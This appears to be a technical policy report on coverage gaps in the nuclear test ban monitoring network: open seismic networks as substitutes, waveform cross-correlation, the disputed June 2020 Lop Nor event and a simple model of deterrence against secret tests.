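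When North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the IMS station at Takasaki was out of operation. The network detected gas from the test only at Yellowknife, about 7,000 km from the test site. With a slightly different wind or a smaller leak, the IMS might have had no radioactive evidence of the test.

Lost air samples are also harder to recover than lost seismic data. Seismologists can look for recordings of the same event from other instruments, but if an air sampler isn't running, the xenon it would have collected soon decays or mixes into the background. A station that has only lost its connection can send its stored measurements later, as two Russian stations did in 2019.

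A single detection is also weak evidence of where the gas came from. Readings from several places and times let analysts trace the gas back along the wind to a smaller area. Eslinger and Miley calculate that for an average of two stations to detect a release, it must be 10^15 Bq in a network of 39 stations, but only 10^14 Bq in a network of 79. Losing a station can therefore leave analysts unable to confidently connect the xenon to a suspicious seismic event, even when another station detects the plume.

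How much a missing radionuclide station matters depends on whether a test leaks radioactive material and where the wind carries it. Losing the only station downwind of a leak could remove the only proof that the explosion was nuclear. If nothing leaks, the whole radionuclide network is useless for that test, so losing one station makes no difference.

### Infrasound

Infrasound stations are most useful for detecting explosions in the air or near the surface, because a deeply buried test sends little sound into the atmosphere. Of the 60 stations, 54 were certified at the end of 2025 and IS54 has been added since, leaving five uncertified. Three were meant for neighbouring countries: IS29 for Iran, IS38 for Pakistan and IS28 probably for India. The other two are IS12 in the Central African Republic and IS15 in Beijing.

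Infrasound can travel thousands of kilometres when warm air and strong winds about 50 km up bend it back towards the ground. It carries much better with these winds than against them. Outside the tropics, the winds generally blow towards the east in winter and the west in summer, so a station that detects an explosion in January might miss an identical one in July. Year-round coverage of a region therefore needs stations on more than one side of it.

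The Center for Monitoring Research, which ran the prototype IDC in the United States, mapped the expected performance of the full network of 60 infrasound stations. It projected that the smallest atmospheric explosion that at least two stations would have a 90% chance of detecting would be between about 0.1 and 0.6 kilotons, depending on location. Where a station is missing, the second detection may have to come from further away, which raises this threshold.

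The cluster of gaps in southern Asia probably matters most. In summer, sound from an explosion over northern India would carry best to the west, where Pakistan's and Iran's stations have not been built. Detection would then depend on more distant stations, such as IS19 in Djibouti, about 4,000 km from Delhi.

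## Scientific and national seismic networks as substitutes

Scientists and earthquake services run their own seismometers around the world, and these fill some of the gaps in the IMS. In China, five of the six places with an IMS seismic station also have a station of the Global Seismographic Network (GSN), whose recordings anyone can download. Recordings from outside the IMS can reveal an event that it missed, or help show that an event was an earthquake. They would be less persuasive than IMS data in a dispute between governments, because the Secretariat has not checked the instruments and most of the data are not authenticated.

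### Who can get the data, and how quickly

The GSN has about 150 stations and provides its data free and in real time, according to *Global Seismographic Network*, a page by EarthScope, the American research consortium that helps run it. Barnhart (2026), in *ANSS Seminar 5/21*, gives about 140 stations, and slides from EarthScope (2025) give about 160. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs two thirds of the network and the US National Science Foundation pays for the rest, according to USGS's *Global seismic networks operated by the U.S. Geological Survey* (2023). Nearly 30 GSN stations already send data directly to the IDC, which leaves about 120 that could add data.

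National networks coordinate through the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN), which lists 93 member institutions, including CTBTO, in 63 countries. Members agree to give free and open access to their data, but they do not have to send it to the federation's archive in the United States. Some members are very open. BGS's *Seismic waveform data from the UK National Seismometer Network* (2026) offers recordings from 170 past and present stations and adds new ones in near real time.

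More countries share summaries of their measurements than share the recordings. The International Seismological Centre's *ISC* describes an exchange of event data with about 150 networks in about 100 countries. The data help build a long-term earthquake catalogue, but analysts need the recordings to compare the shapes of waves.

Data from outside the IMS can help produce a public location within an hour of an event. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC, 2022) posted a manual location for a magnitude 4.5 event in southern Xinjiang, in north-western China, and last updated it 31 minutes after the event. It used eight stations, including Karatau, an array in Kazakhstan that is not part of the IMS. However, all eight lay within an 87-degree arc as seen from the event, which made the location less reliable.

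Access to the main archive is becoming less convenient. EarthScope announced in *News & Features* that it will limit hourly and daily downloads from 26 October 2026 and require a login from 15 December. These changes should matter little to someone examining one suspected test, but they will slow searches through decades of recordings.

### Stations closer to the source

*Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory Strategic Vision* (Ringler, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists ten GSN stations in China. The station at Urumqi is roughly 250 km from the Lop Nor test site, compared with about 760 km for the IMS array at Makanchi. Another, at Mudanjiang in the north-east, recorded North Korea's 2017 nuclear test from 366 km away, at a time when China had no certified IMS seismic station.

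A single GSN station can't fully replace an IMS array, even in the same place. In the earlier five-station example, losing the best station raised the IMS threshold by 0.27 magnitude units. Suppose that station was a nine-sensor array, and analysts replaced it with a single open station on equally quiet ground, which would be about 0.48 units less sensitive. The threshold would then be only 0.10 units above its original level, so the substitute would recover more than half of the loss. Hailar, which has both an IMS array and a GSN station, is roughly in this situation. Lanzhou, the site of China's other primary array, has no GSN station.

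NORSAR's trial at Lop Nor is good evidence of what a mixed network can do in that region, but it does not show how much the stations outside the IMS contributed, because careful calibration also lowered the threshold.

How small an event the extra stations can detect depends heavily on how quiet the ground is at their sites. Ringler and colleagues mapped the theoretical detection threshold of the stations that the USGS earthquake centre uses worldwide, requiring a clear signal at ten or more stations for a detection. The threshold would be between magnitude 2.4 and 3.0 if every site were as quiet as the quietest on Earth, and between 4.8 and 5.4 if every site were as noisy as the noisiest. The real threshold lies between these extremes, and knowing the number of stations does little to narrow the range.

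A station inside the country of interest does not always record the clearest signal. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) studied a magnitude 4.8 event near China's Lop Nor test site in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*. The best signals came from stations in central Asia and Alaska. Stations in China, Europe and Australia recorded poorer ones, probably because an earthquake radiates more energy in some directions than in others. An explosion radiates energy more evenly, so nearby Chinese stations would have a better chance of recording one well.

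Outside data can also help the IMS locate events more accurately, even without adding detections. To locate an event, analysts need to know how long seismic waves take to reach each station, which varies with the rock they pass through. In *Reference Events for Regional Seismic Phases at IMS Stations in China*, Waldhauser and Richards (2004) assembled past events whose positions were known, typically to about 5 km, to calibrate six IMS stations.

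### Finding weak events with old recordings

Long archives are most useful for waveform cross-correlation. The IDC's standard software looks for any sudden rise in energy, but this method looks for a signal with the same shape as an earlier recording. It has four main steps:

1. Analysts choose a template, which is a station's recording of an earlier event, and filter it to suitable frequencies. Schaff and Waldhauser (2010), in *One Magnitude Unit Reduction in Detection Threshold by Cross Correlation*, used 50 seconds of recording between 0.5 and 5 Hz for China. They centred it on the Lg wave, a strong, drawn-out wave that reflects repeatedly within the crust.
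2. Software slides the template along a new recording. At each position it calculates the correlation coefficient, c = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²), where x is the template and y is the new data. Identical shapes give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. The size of the event cancels out.
3. The software averages the coefficients for the three directions of ground motion and divides the result by its typical level over the previous 20 seconds. A ratio above a chosen limit, such as 6, counts as a possible detection.
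4. Other stations should show a match at a consistent time. If they do not, the first match may be a coincidence.

A calculation shows why this can find signals weaker than the noise. A 50-second recording with a bandwidth of 4.5 Hz contains about 450 independent values (twice the bandwidth times the duration), so random noise would typically give a coefficient of about 1/√450, or 0.05. Schaff and Waldhauser cite an earlier test in which a limit of 0.27 produced no false alarms in 36 days of data. In ideal noise, a perfectly matching signal would reach that limit with an amplitude only 0.28 times that of the noise. A standard detector needs a signal roughly three times as strong as the noise, which is about ten times larger than the matching signal, a difference of one magnitude unit.

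#### How large the gain is in practice

Schaff and Waldhauser compared correlation with a standard detector on 18,886 catalogued events in China. The standard detector, which imitated the procedures of the prototype IDC, found 8,358. Correlation found 12,902 but missed 1,295 that the standard detector had found, so it works best as a supplement.

The improvement in the threshold depends heavily on how one measures it. Correlation lowered the magnitude at which half of the catalogued events were detected from 3.7 to 2.1, a gain of 1.6 units. It lowered the magnitude above which 95% of each method's detections lay by only 0.2 units, from 3.0 to 2.8. The 0.2 figure is probably too low, because the catalogue contained few events below magnitude 2.8 for either method to find. A third measure, which corrects for the number of events available at each magnitude, gave a gain of about 0.9 units. In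 a similar test at Parkfield in California, correlation found 1,357 of 5,076 earthquakes and the standard detector found 140.

A reduction of one magnitude unit in the detection threshold is a reasonable summary of these results, and it would make the smallest detectable explosion 10 to 20 times smaller. But the tests were easier than a real search for a secret nuclear explosion. Every catalogued event could serve as a template for every other, and in the China test the software searched only within 30 seconds of when each known signal should have arrived, which nobody would know in a real search. Schaff and Waldhauser put the false-alarm rate for a gain of this size at about one a day, which analysts could manage for one test site but not for thousands of templates worldwide.

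The IDC has tried correlation, but Kitov notes that its reviewed bulletin omits the extra events the method finds because the centre has no procedure for adding them.

#### When there is no earlier event to match

The method depends on a suitable earlier event. Schaff and Richards (2004), in *Repeating Seismic Events in China*, compared GSN recordings of about 14,000 earthquakes and explosions in and near China from 1985 to 2000. About 10% were repeating events, with a near-identical partner within about 1 km. Jiang, Li and Wu (2008), in *Repeating events in North China*, used recordings from a denser network around Beijing and found a significantly higher share.

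Detection needs much less similarity than this, which is why correlation could find 68% of the events in the later study. The template event can also be much larger than the one it matches. In one Chinese earthquake sequence, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake matched one of magnitude 2.5, whose waves were about 2,000 times smaller. But most matching pairs at Parkfield were within a kilometre of each other. Kitov puts the limit on this distance at several kilometres for nearby stations and tens of kilometres for very distant ones.

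A state that tests at an old site therefore takes a greater risk than one that digs a new tunnel in a region with few earthquakes. For Lop Nor, the best templates are recordings of China's own nuclear tests, which ended in 1996. The IDC received no data from Chinese stations until 2014, so its archive for Hailar and Lanzhou cannot include them. Scientific stations with older records can help here. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, so analysts would have to use earthquakes or mining blasts as templates, and these would match a nuclear explosion less well.

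#### Telling events apart and locating them

An archive can also help identify an event. On 16 August 1997, a small event near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya raised suspicions of a secret test. Researchers used its waveform as a template and found a similar aftershock four hours later. Schaff and Waldhauser call this very strong evidence of an earthquake, because nuclear tests this small had not produced aftershocks and the collapse of an explosion's cavity would have produced a very different waveform. Gibbons and colleagues likewise found that the Lop Nor event of February 2022 resembled earlier earthquakes in the region more than it resembled past nuclear tests.

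Matching waveforms also gives much better locations, because analysts can measure the difference between two arrival times very precisely. Schaff and Richards, in *Lg-Wave Cross Correlation and Double-Difference Location*, located 28 earthquakes in north-eastern China to within about 150 metres of one another, using four or five stations 500 to 1,000 km away. Conference slides from CTBTO (2017) extend the approach to 3,689 events across China, about a fifth of those in the original catalogue, with an average uncertainty of 420 metres. These positions are relative to other events, so to direct inspectors to a site, analysts would also need the true position of at least one event in the group, such as a past test whose location is known.

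### What China, India, Iran and Pakistan make available

The table compares each country's IMS seismic stations with its participation in the two main open networks. The data come from the GSN station list, FDSN's membership list and its registry of 31 data centres.

| Country | Certified IMS seismic stations | GSN stations listed | Members of the federation | Data centres in the federation's registry |
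|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2 of 6 | 10 | 2 institutions | None on the mainland |
| India | None allotted | None | None | None |
| Iran | 1 of 3 | None | 1 institution | None |
| Pakistan | 0 of 1 | 1 | None | None |

China is by far the most open of the four by this measure, although mostly because of stations in a foreign-funded network. All four of its uncertified auxiliary stations are in places that also have a GSN station. The lists do not show whether the two networks share equipment there, but the delay in certifying the stations is probably not due to a wish to keep seismic data from those places secret.

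Pakistan's GSN station at Nilore, near Islamabad, is roughly 750 km from India's test site at Pokhran, so it could partly make up for the lack of IMS stations in both countries. The station also suggests that Pakistan has no general objection to sharing seismic data with foreigners, and that its reasons for leaving PS29 unbuilt have more to do with the treaty.

Iran's member of the federation is the International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology, which also built PS21. As a member, it has agreed in principle to open access, but the membership list does not show which recordings the institute releases or how soon. The GSN is a poor substitute in northern Iran. Its nearest station to the October 2024 Semnan earthquake is at Garni in Armenia, about 900 km away, farther than the IMS array in Turkmenistan.

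India is the largest gap, with no IMS or GSN stations and no member of the federation. Its agencies may publish earthquake lists or share recordings in other ways, but an outside analyst looking for small events in India would have to rely mainly on stations in neighbouring countries.

### Why outside data are easier to dispute

An IMS station digitally signs its data with a secret key. The IDC uses the matching public key to check whether anyone has altered the data since then. A signature cannot show whether someone has tampered with the sensor itself, so IMS seismic stations also report whether someone has opened the instrument vault, whether the clock is synchronised and whether a calibration signal is running, as Coyne and colleagues describe.

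Most open stations were never meant to provide this kind of proof. A government accused of testing could claim that a foreign operator had invented or altered a recording. That claim would be weak for a large event, because dozens of stations under different owners would have recorded the same waves. But the open stations matter most for very small events, which perhaps only one or two stations record well. Those stations are likely to be inside the accused country, where its government may control them. It could alter or delete their data, and there might be no other good recording to expose the change.

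A government that withholds IMS data can also close a scientific station or order its national service to stop publishing. The GSN's ten Chinese stations depend on China's consent as much as the IMS arrays do. Anyone with access to EarthScope's archive could check whether the GSN station at Hailar kept sending data when the IMS array there stopped during the interruption of 2018 and 2019. If it did, China was probably not trying to hide seismic signals in that area. If both stopped together, concealment is somewhat more plausible.

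The GSN's American ownership could make a host country more cautious. Ringler and colleagues note that networks run by their laboratory supply data to the US Air Force centre that monitors explosions worldwide. A host might tolerate this for the sake of earthquake research and tsunami warnings, then change its mind if relations with Washington worsen.

American funding is another weak point. The National Science Foundation funds its share of the work in cycles of five to ten years. In May 2025, five months before a new cycle was due to begin, EarthScope reported that the funding review was still under way. The facility was operating in October 2026, so it evidently received funding. The USGS also has a maintenance backlog, including ageing digitisers, which convert a sensor's signal into data. IMS stations have old equipment too, but a treaty lists their sites and many governments fund them,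 so no single budget decision can close a large part of the network.

### What the treaty lets states do with outside data

The treaty provides a formal way for national stations to contribute data to the system. Under Article IV, a party may ask the Secretariat to certify one of its stations to IMS standards, at the party's expense, and to arrange for authentication of the station's data. If the Executive Council agrees, the station becomes a "cooperating national facility". The IDC must then draw on the station's data if a party asks it to do so to help clarify a suspicious event or consider an inspection request.

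This route is better suited to adding stations in willing states than to filling the worst gaps. India could not be forced to offer a station, and no state can offer one on another's territory without that state's cooperation. The route is also unavailable for now, because there is no Executive Council to approve a station.

States can also support an inspection request with outside data, as part of their national technical means, without the Secretariat's approval. Article IV requires them to obtain the data in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. The treaty does not define national technical means in detail, so a government might object that data downloaded from a foreign public network do not qualify. This objection seems weak if the requesting state's own experts have analysed the data, and the request could in any case combine them with IMS data.

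The IDC's standard bulletins differ because the Protocol requires the centre to produce them from IMS data. This helps because all the signatories have agreed on the stations and their technical standards, and they can check the IDC's work against the same recordings. If the centre added whichever open stations were available that day, its detection threshold would depend partly on the budgets and decisions of outside operators. An accused state could also claim that the choice of stations was biased, particularly if many were American.

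The Protocol lets a party bring outside data to the IDC and ask for expert help in identifying the source of an event. The centre can then analyse them alongside IMS data. The result is available to all parties, but it counts as the requesting state's product, not as a finding by the organisation. A signatory can already do the same work itself, since it receives the IMS data from Vienna and can download the open recordings.

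## The disputed event near Lop Nor on 22 June 2020

At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, PS23, the IMS array at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, recorded a very weak signal from the direction of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. The United States says it came from a secret nuclear test, which China denies. Neither the Secretariat nor NORSAR could determine the cause from the seismic data, mainly because the signal was so weak. Gaps in the IMS explain little of the uncertainty, although recordings from closer to the test site might have settled part of the argument.

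### The accusation and China's denial

At the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, US Under Secretary of State DiNanno accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and of muffling its explosions to hide them from seismometers (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He also said that China was preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons". He did not give a yield for the 2020 event or any seismic data.

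*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned any such testing. Either American officials reached their conclusion after that report or they had chosen not to publish it.

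Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the seismic evidence on 17 February. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* reported him as saying that PS23 had measured a magnitude 2.75 explosion at the Lop Nor test grounds, 720 km away, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything else. He would not say how large the explosion was or whether the United States had other intelligence about it. AP's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* reported that he was slightly more cautious in Geneva six days later, when he called the event "a probable explosion".

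China's first detailed denial, on 11 February, relied on the Secretariat. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the IMS had detected nothing consistent with a test and that this "fully demonstrates" the charge was groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). That conclusion was too strong, because the IMS can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and so cannot rule out a smaller one. After the Secretariat confirmed that it had detected something, China continued to deny the test but did not comment on the signals (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026).

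China also says that the United States wants a pretext to resume its own testing. In August, Yeaw was still citing suspected Chinese tests to justify American preparations (Salem 2026, *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization*). Using the accusation this way gives the United States a motive to present weak evidence as strong, but it does not show that the accusation is false.

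### Two statements from Vienna

On 6 February CTBTO (2026) said that nothing the IMS recorded on 22 June 2020 looked like a nuclear test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) said that the IMS had detected two seismic events at 09:18 UTC on the day in question, 12 seconds apart. Both were far too small for the Secretariat to assess their cause with confidence from the seismic data alone.

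The first statement concerned reports of tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes, with no time of day given, while the second concerned a specific minute. Even allowing for this difference, the two are hard to reconcile. If the Secretariat could not tell what caused the events, an explosion was one possible cause, so the first statement was too strong.

Shigeru Osugi of the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) also found the change puzzling. The second statement came on the day Yeaw spoke, which led Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, to suggest that American officials might have been in contact with the Secretariat.

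The IDC's three-station rule for its reviewed bulletin may explain part of the change. Kitov found only one bulletin event in a wide area around Lop Nor that day, at 10:38 UTC, so anyone who searched the bulletin for a suspicious event would have missed the 09:18 signals. The rule doesn't explain the whole change, because the Secretariat said it had carried out more detailed analyses before issuing its first statement.

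### Where the signals came from

The Secretariat placed the events near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E. Both positions are more than 100 km from the test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, and about 60 km from each other. Yeaw placed the event at the test site itself.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the Secretariat's two positions and the test site all lie in the same direction from Makanchi to within about three degrees. The Secretariat's positions are farther away, at about 870 km compared with about 760 km for the test site.

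An analyst with only one station estimates distance from the delay between the compressional and shear waves. At typical speeds for waves travelling just below the crust (about 8.1 and 4.6 km per second), a ten-second error in timing the shear wave would change the estimated distance by slightly more than 100 km. This error is possible because the shear waves were weak and an analyst could have matched one to the wrong event of the pair. The Secretariat's coordinates therefore neither rule out the test site nor support Yeaw's location. Liang reported that NORSAR also found the signal but warned that "the precise epicentral location cannot be tightly constrained".

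Yeaw described a single explosion, but the recording released by the United States shows two signals, which is another problem for the American account. The seismologist Steven Gibbons noticed an earlier signal, from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one that the Americans had lined up with the first waves of past earthquakes. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reproduced his post of 25 February, written before he had published a conclusion. If the Americans lined up the recordings correctly, the earlier signal must come from a separate event.

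*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, attributes the second signal to the collapse of an underground chamber after an explosion. This fits poorly with the American recording, in which the later signal is apparently taken to be the explosion, because a collapse could not have come before the explosion that caused it. Two small earthquakes a few seconds apart would explain the two signals at least as well.

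### How large an explosion would be

The relation for well-coupled explosions in hard rock at Lop Nor, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log10(Y), gives a rough yield for a magnitude 2.75 event:

log10(Y) = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27, so Y ≈ 0.005 kilotons, or about 5 tonnes.

A slope of 1.0, which probably suits very small explosions better, gives a yield of 20 tonnes. Published estimates are similar. Osugi reports NORSAR's range as 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP attributes an estimate of 10 tonnes to the State Department. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog gives the administration's figure as 100 tonnes, but a well-coupled explosion of that size would have had a magnitude of about 3.5 to 3.7.

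All these figures are extrapolations. China's known underground tests at Lop Nor had yields of about 1 to 650 kilotons and magnitudes of about 4.5 to 6.5, according to Waldhauser et al. The relation fits that range well, but a magnitude 2.75 event produces waves more than 50 times weaker than the smallest of these tests did. A magnitude based on one station is also uncertain, and an error of 0.3 units would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

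An explosion muffled by a large underground chamber could have been much larger, possibly hundreds of tonnes.

SWP uses this possibility to argue that the explosion was probably nuclear, because legally permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. The argument is circular because the larger yield depends on assuming that China muffled the explosion, and nobody has published independent evidence that it did. If China did not muffle it, the explosion was small enough to have been an ordinary chemical charge.

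### Explosion or earthquake

The best evidence for an explosion is the ratios between the different seismic waves. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR that these were consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event remained possible (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). NORSAR published the conclusion that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

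Relying on one station matters because an earthquake radiates seismic waves unevenly. Makanchi could lie in a direction where the shear waves were weak, which would make an earthquake look like an explosion. If a second good recording from a different direction also showed weak shear waves, the case for an explosion would be considerably stronger.

Yeaw argued that the event was not a mining blast because the signals indicated a "single fire explosion". Mines usually set off many charges in sequence, so this is a reasonable argument against a typical mining blast. It does not exclude a single chemical charge, and no seismic recording can show that an explosion of this size was nuclear. Yeaw's claim requires showing separately that the event was an explosion, that it took place at the test site, and that it was nuclear. The public seismic evidence gives some support to the first point, is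 compatible with the second, and provides no evidence for or against the third.

Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, told NPR that the United States might have secret intelligence that supports the claim. But as of 17 February no other government had confirmed it, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

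### Other searches for evidence

Kitov's reprocessing of the IMS data appears to be the only seismological paper on the event so far. He used waveform cross-correlation to search three days of data, from 21 to 23 June, because the news reports had not made clear which time zone the date referred to.

The search produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Software created all 30, and no analyst has reviewed them. Kitov suspected that most came from mines or other industry, because 20 of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 and most were in places with a history of activity. He did not say whether any of them matched the 09:18 signals.

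A failure to find the disputed event would prove little. Kitov used 76 earlier events as templates, all from 2003 or later, so none was a Chinese nuclear test. His search area covered about 580,000 square kilometres. If each template worked for events up to 10 km away, a generous range for nearby stations, all 76 would cover at most 4% of that area.

Satellite images were inconclusive too. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. This is weak evidence against a test because the site is large, the images were taken three months apart, and a small underground explosion might leave nothing visible on the surface.

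Rodgers and Bermudez also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the test site that day. The nearest event they mention was a magnitude 4.1 about 200 km away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. This was almost certainly the 10:38 UTC event in the IDC's bulletin, since China is eight hours ahead of UTC. Kitov considered it too strong to mistake for a hidden test.

Osugi notes that nobody has announced a detection of radioactive material from the event, but this too is only weak evidence against a test. If xenon production is proportional to yield, a 10-tonne nuclear explosion would produce at most about 10^14 becquerels of xenon-133, and a 1% leak would release at most about 10^12. In simulations by Eslinger and colleagues, 39 stations detected only about a fifth of leaks ten times that size. The network would therefore probably have missed a 1% leak even with every planned station working.

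### Which stations could have recorded it

Except for Makanchi, public records do not show which stations in and around China were transmitting at 09:18 UTC that day. The table lists what is known about the most relevant stations and gives a rough judgement of what each could have recorded.

| Station | Distance from the test site | Transmitting on 22 June 2020? | What it could have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
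| Makanchi, IMS array PS23 | 760 km | Yes | It recorded the signals |
| Lanzhou, IMS array PS13 | 1,450 km | Probably | At best a faint signal, but from the opposite side |
| Hailar, IMS array PS12 | Over 2,500 km | Probably | Very likely nothing useful |
| China's four uncertified IMS auxiliary stations | All further than Lanzhou | Not established | Very likely nothing useful |
| Urumqi, open GSN station | 250 km | Not established | Probably a usable signal if the site was quiet |

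Lanzhou and Hailar were probably transmitting during the disputed event, but the evidence is indirect. About two months earlier, the Secretariat said that China's certified stations were transmitting almost without interruption, and in its next compliance report the State Department did not repeat its complaint about missing data.

Urumqi is the most promising station in the table. It is much closer than Makanchi to the test site and to the Secretariat's two positions, and it would have recorded the waves from a different direction. A clear recording there could have narrowed the location and shown whether the shear waves were weak in that direction too. Researchers can still check this if EarthScope's archive holds data from Urumqi for that minute. SWP says national monitoring stations also recorded the event but does not name them.

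Even a station in the right region may not have recorded such a small event. The February 2022 earthquake near Lop Nor that Gibbons and colleagues studied had a magnitude of 4.8 and produced waves about 110 times stronger than a magnitude 2.75 event would. For a similar event of magnitude 2.75 to reach three times the noise level at a station, the earthquake would have to exceed 300 times the noise level there.

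### Missing data or a weak signal

The network recorded the event at 10:38 UTC in the same part of China, 80 minutes after the disputed signals. Its body-wave magnitude was 3.87, so its waves were about 13 times stronger than those of the disputed event, and the IDC linked 19 compressional-wave arrivals to it in its bulletin. The network was evidently working well enough that day to record a moderately small event many times. The disputed event left a useful public record at only one station mainly because it was so small.

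Completing the IMS would have made little difference. None of China's uncertified stations is close to Lop Nor, and even NORSAR's specially calibrated trial at the test site lowered the threshold only to about magnitude 3.0. China's earlier data interruptions probably made no difference either, although they make it harder for outsiders to assume that its stations were transmitting.

Missing data matter more for locating the event and for telling whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The most useful extra recordings would come from within a few hundred kilometres of the test site, where the treaty places no seismic stations. According to AP, Yeaw said that China had refused in talks to accept stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. Recordings from stations that close could probably have settled both questions. Building every station on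 the treaty's list would not close this gap, because it results from the network's design.

Better seismic data could not have shown whether an explosion was nuclear. Had the treaty been in force, inspectors would have needed a more accurate location for the event before they could choose where to carry out an on-site inspection. A circular search area of the maximum size the treaty allows would be about 36 km across, but the Secretariat's two positions are about 60 km apart, and the test site is more than 100 km from either. After six years, any xenon-133 from the event would also have decayed.

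## Whether a network with known gaps still deters cheating

A monitoring network can deter a secret nuclear test without being certain to detect it. Suppose a government gains G from an undetected test, suffers a net loss of L if other states catch it, and gets zero if it complies. If p is the probability of detection, the expected value of testing is

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is negative when p is greater than G / (G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, any detection probability above 20% makes the test a bad bet.

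| Loss if caught, relative to the gain | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|
| A quarter as large | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Four times as large | 20% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |

By this measure a network can lose a lot of sensitivity and still deter. In the earlier five-station example, losing the best station cut the chance of detection from 87% to 51%, which is still far above 20%. The National Research Council's 2012 report set an even lower threshold, judging that an evader would not plan a test with more than a 10% chance of detection. In the model, that implies the loss from being caught is at least nine times the gain from an undetected test, so the council was assuming that a state caught testing would suffer heavily.

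### When detection does not lead to a penalty

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a detected test will be punished. Before a government is penalized for a secret test, the network has to detect the event, analysts have to identify it as an explosion, someone has to show that it was nuclear, and other governments have to respond. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of these steps, each given the ones before, are 90%, 80%, 50% and 50%. The chance of a penalty is then only 18%, which isn't enough to deter a state that would lose four times what it gained. A very good seismic network can therefore fail as a deterrent. If governments punished fewer than one in five detected tests, even perfect detection would not deter this state.

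The loss L could be informal, such as a rival resuming its own tests or allies withdrawing support. A state caught testing still keeps its measurements, so if they are worth more to it than L, no probability of detection will deter it. Some states also want other countries to know about their tests, which is why the National Research Council excluded North Korea from its reasoning about evasion.

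The model also assigns a compliant state a payoff of zero, although other states might wrongly accuse it. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes false alarms in its analysis of inspections. If a state loses as much from a false accusation as from a true one, and a false accusation has probability f, the detection probability needed to deter cheating becomes (G + fL) / (G + L). With L at four times G, a 5% risk of a false accusation raises the required probability from 20% to 24%. If China did not test in June 2020, the American accusation was a false alarm and slightly weakens China's reasons for complying.

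### Repeated tests and permanent gaps

Each additional secret test usually raises a state's chance of being caught. The National Research Council calculates that a state with a 90% chance of hiding one test has an 81% chance of hiding two and a 73% chance of hiding three. If each test carries a 20% risk of detection, the chance that at least one of four tests is detected is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. This matters because nuclear-armed states have generally needed several tests to gain confidence in a new type of weapon.

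The calculation assumes that the chance of detection is independent for each test. Suppose instead that the 20% reflects doubt about whether the network covers the site, and that it will detect either every test there or none. Four tests then carry the same 20% risk of detection as one.

The difference is large for a government that needs all four results before any of them is useful. If G is the value of the whole series, independent risks deter the government when the loss is more than about 0.7 times G. With the single shared risk, the loss has to be more than four times G, which is almost six times the threshold for independent risks.

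Real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the network has a one-in-four chance of covering a site and detects 80% of tests at the sites it covers. The first test again carries a 20% risk of detection. If nobody detects it, the site is probably uncovered, so the risk of the second test falls to 5%. All four together carry a risk of 25%.

The tester benefits from this only if it knows that nobody detected the first test, and other countries' silence is poor evidence of that. The United States made its accusation about June 2020 more than five years later.

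Permanent gaps are worse for deterrence than random outages that cause the same average loss of data. Any signatory can see which stations are sending data to Vienna, so it could try to time a test for an outage. But it could not be sure how long the outage would last, or whether the station was still recording and would send its data later, as two Russian stations did in 2019. An unbuilt station such as Pakistan's PS29 records nothing, and anyone can find out that it does not exist.

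A host country can also create a gap by cutting off data from its own station, but this may attract attention, as it did when Russia cut off data in 2019. A government planning a test would have to weigh the evidence it could suppress against the suspicion it would raise.

### The weakest place a state can use

Two monitoring networks could each have 90% average coverage of a country's ten possible test sites. One detects 90% of tests at every site because each site loses coverage a tenth of the time, unpredictably. The other detects every test at nine sites and none at the tenth, so a government that knows where the gap is can test there without risk of detection by the network.

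A global average is a poor guide to deterrence for the same reason. Deterrence depends on how well the network monitors the weakest spot that a particular government could use. That spot needs suitable rock and enough privacy to dig, and in practice it has to be on the government's own territory because, as the National Research Council points out, no state could excavate a cavity in another state without that state's knowledge. Poor coverage of a remote ocean therefore does little to help a government that wants to test underground at home.

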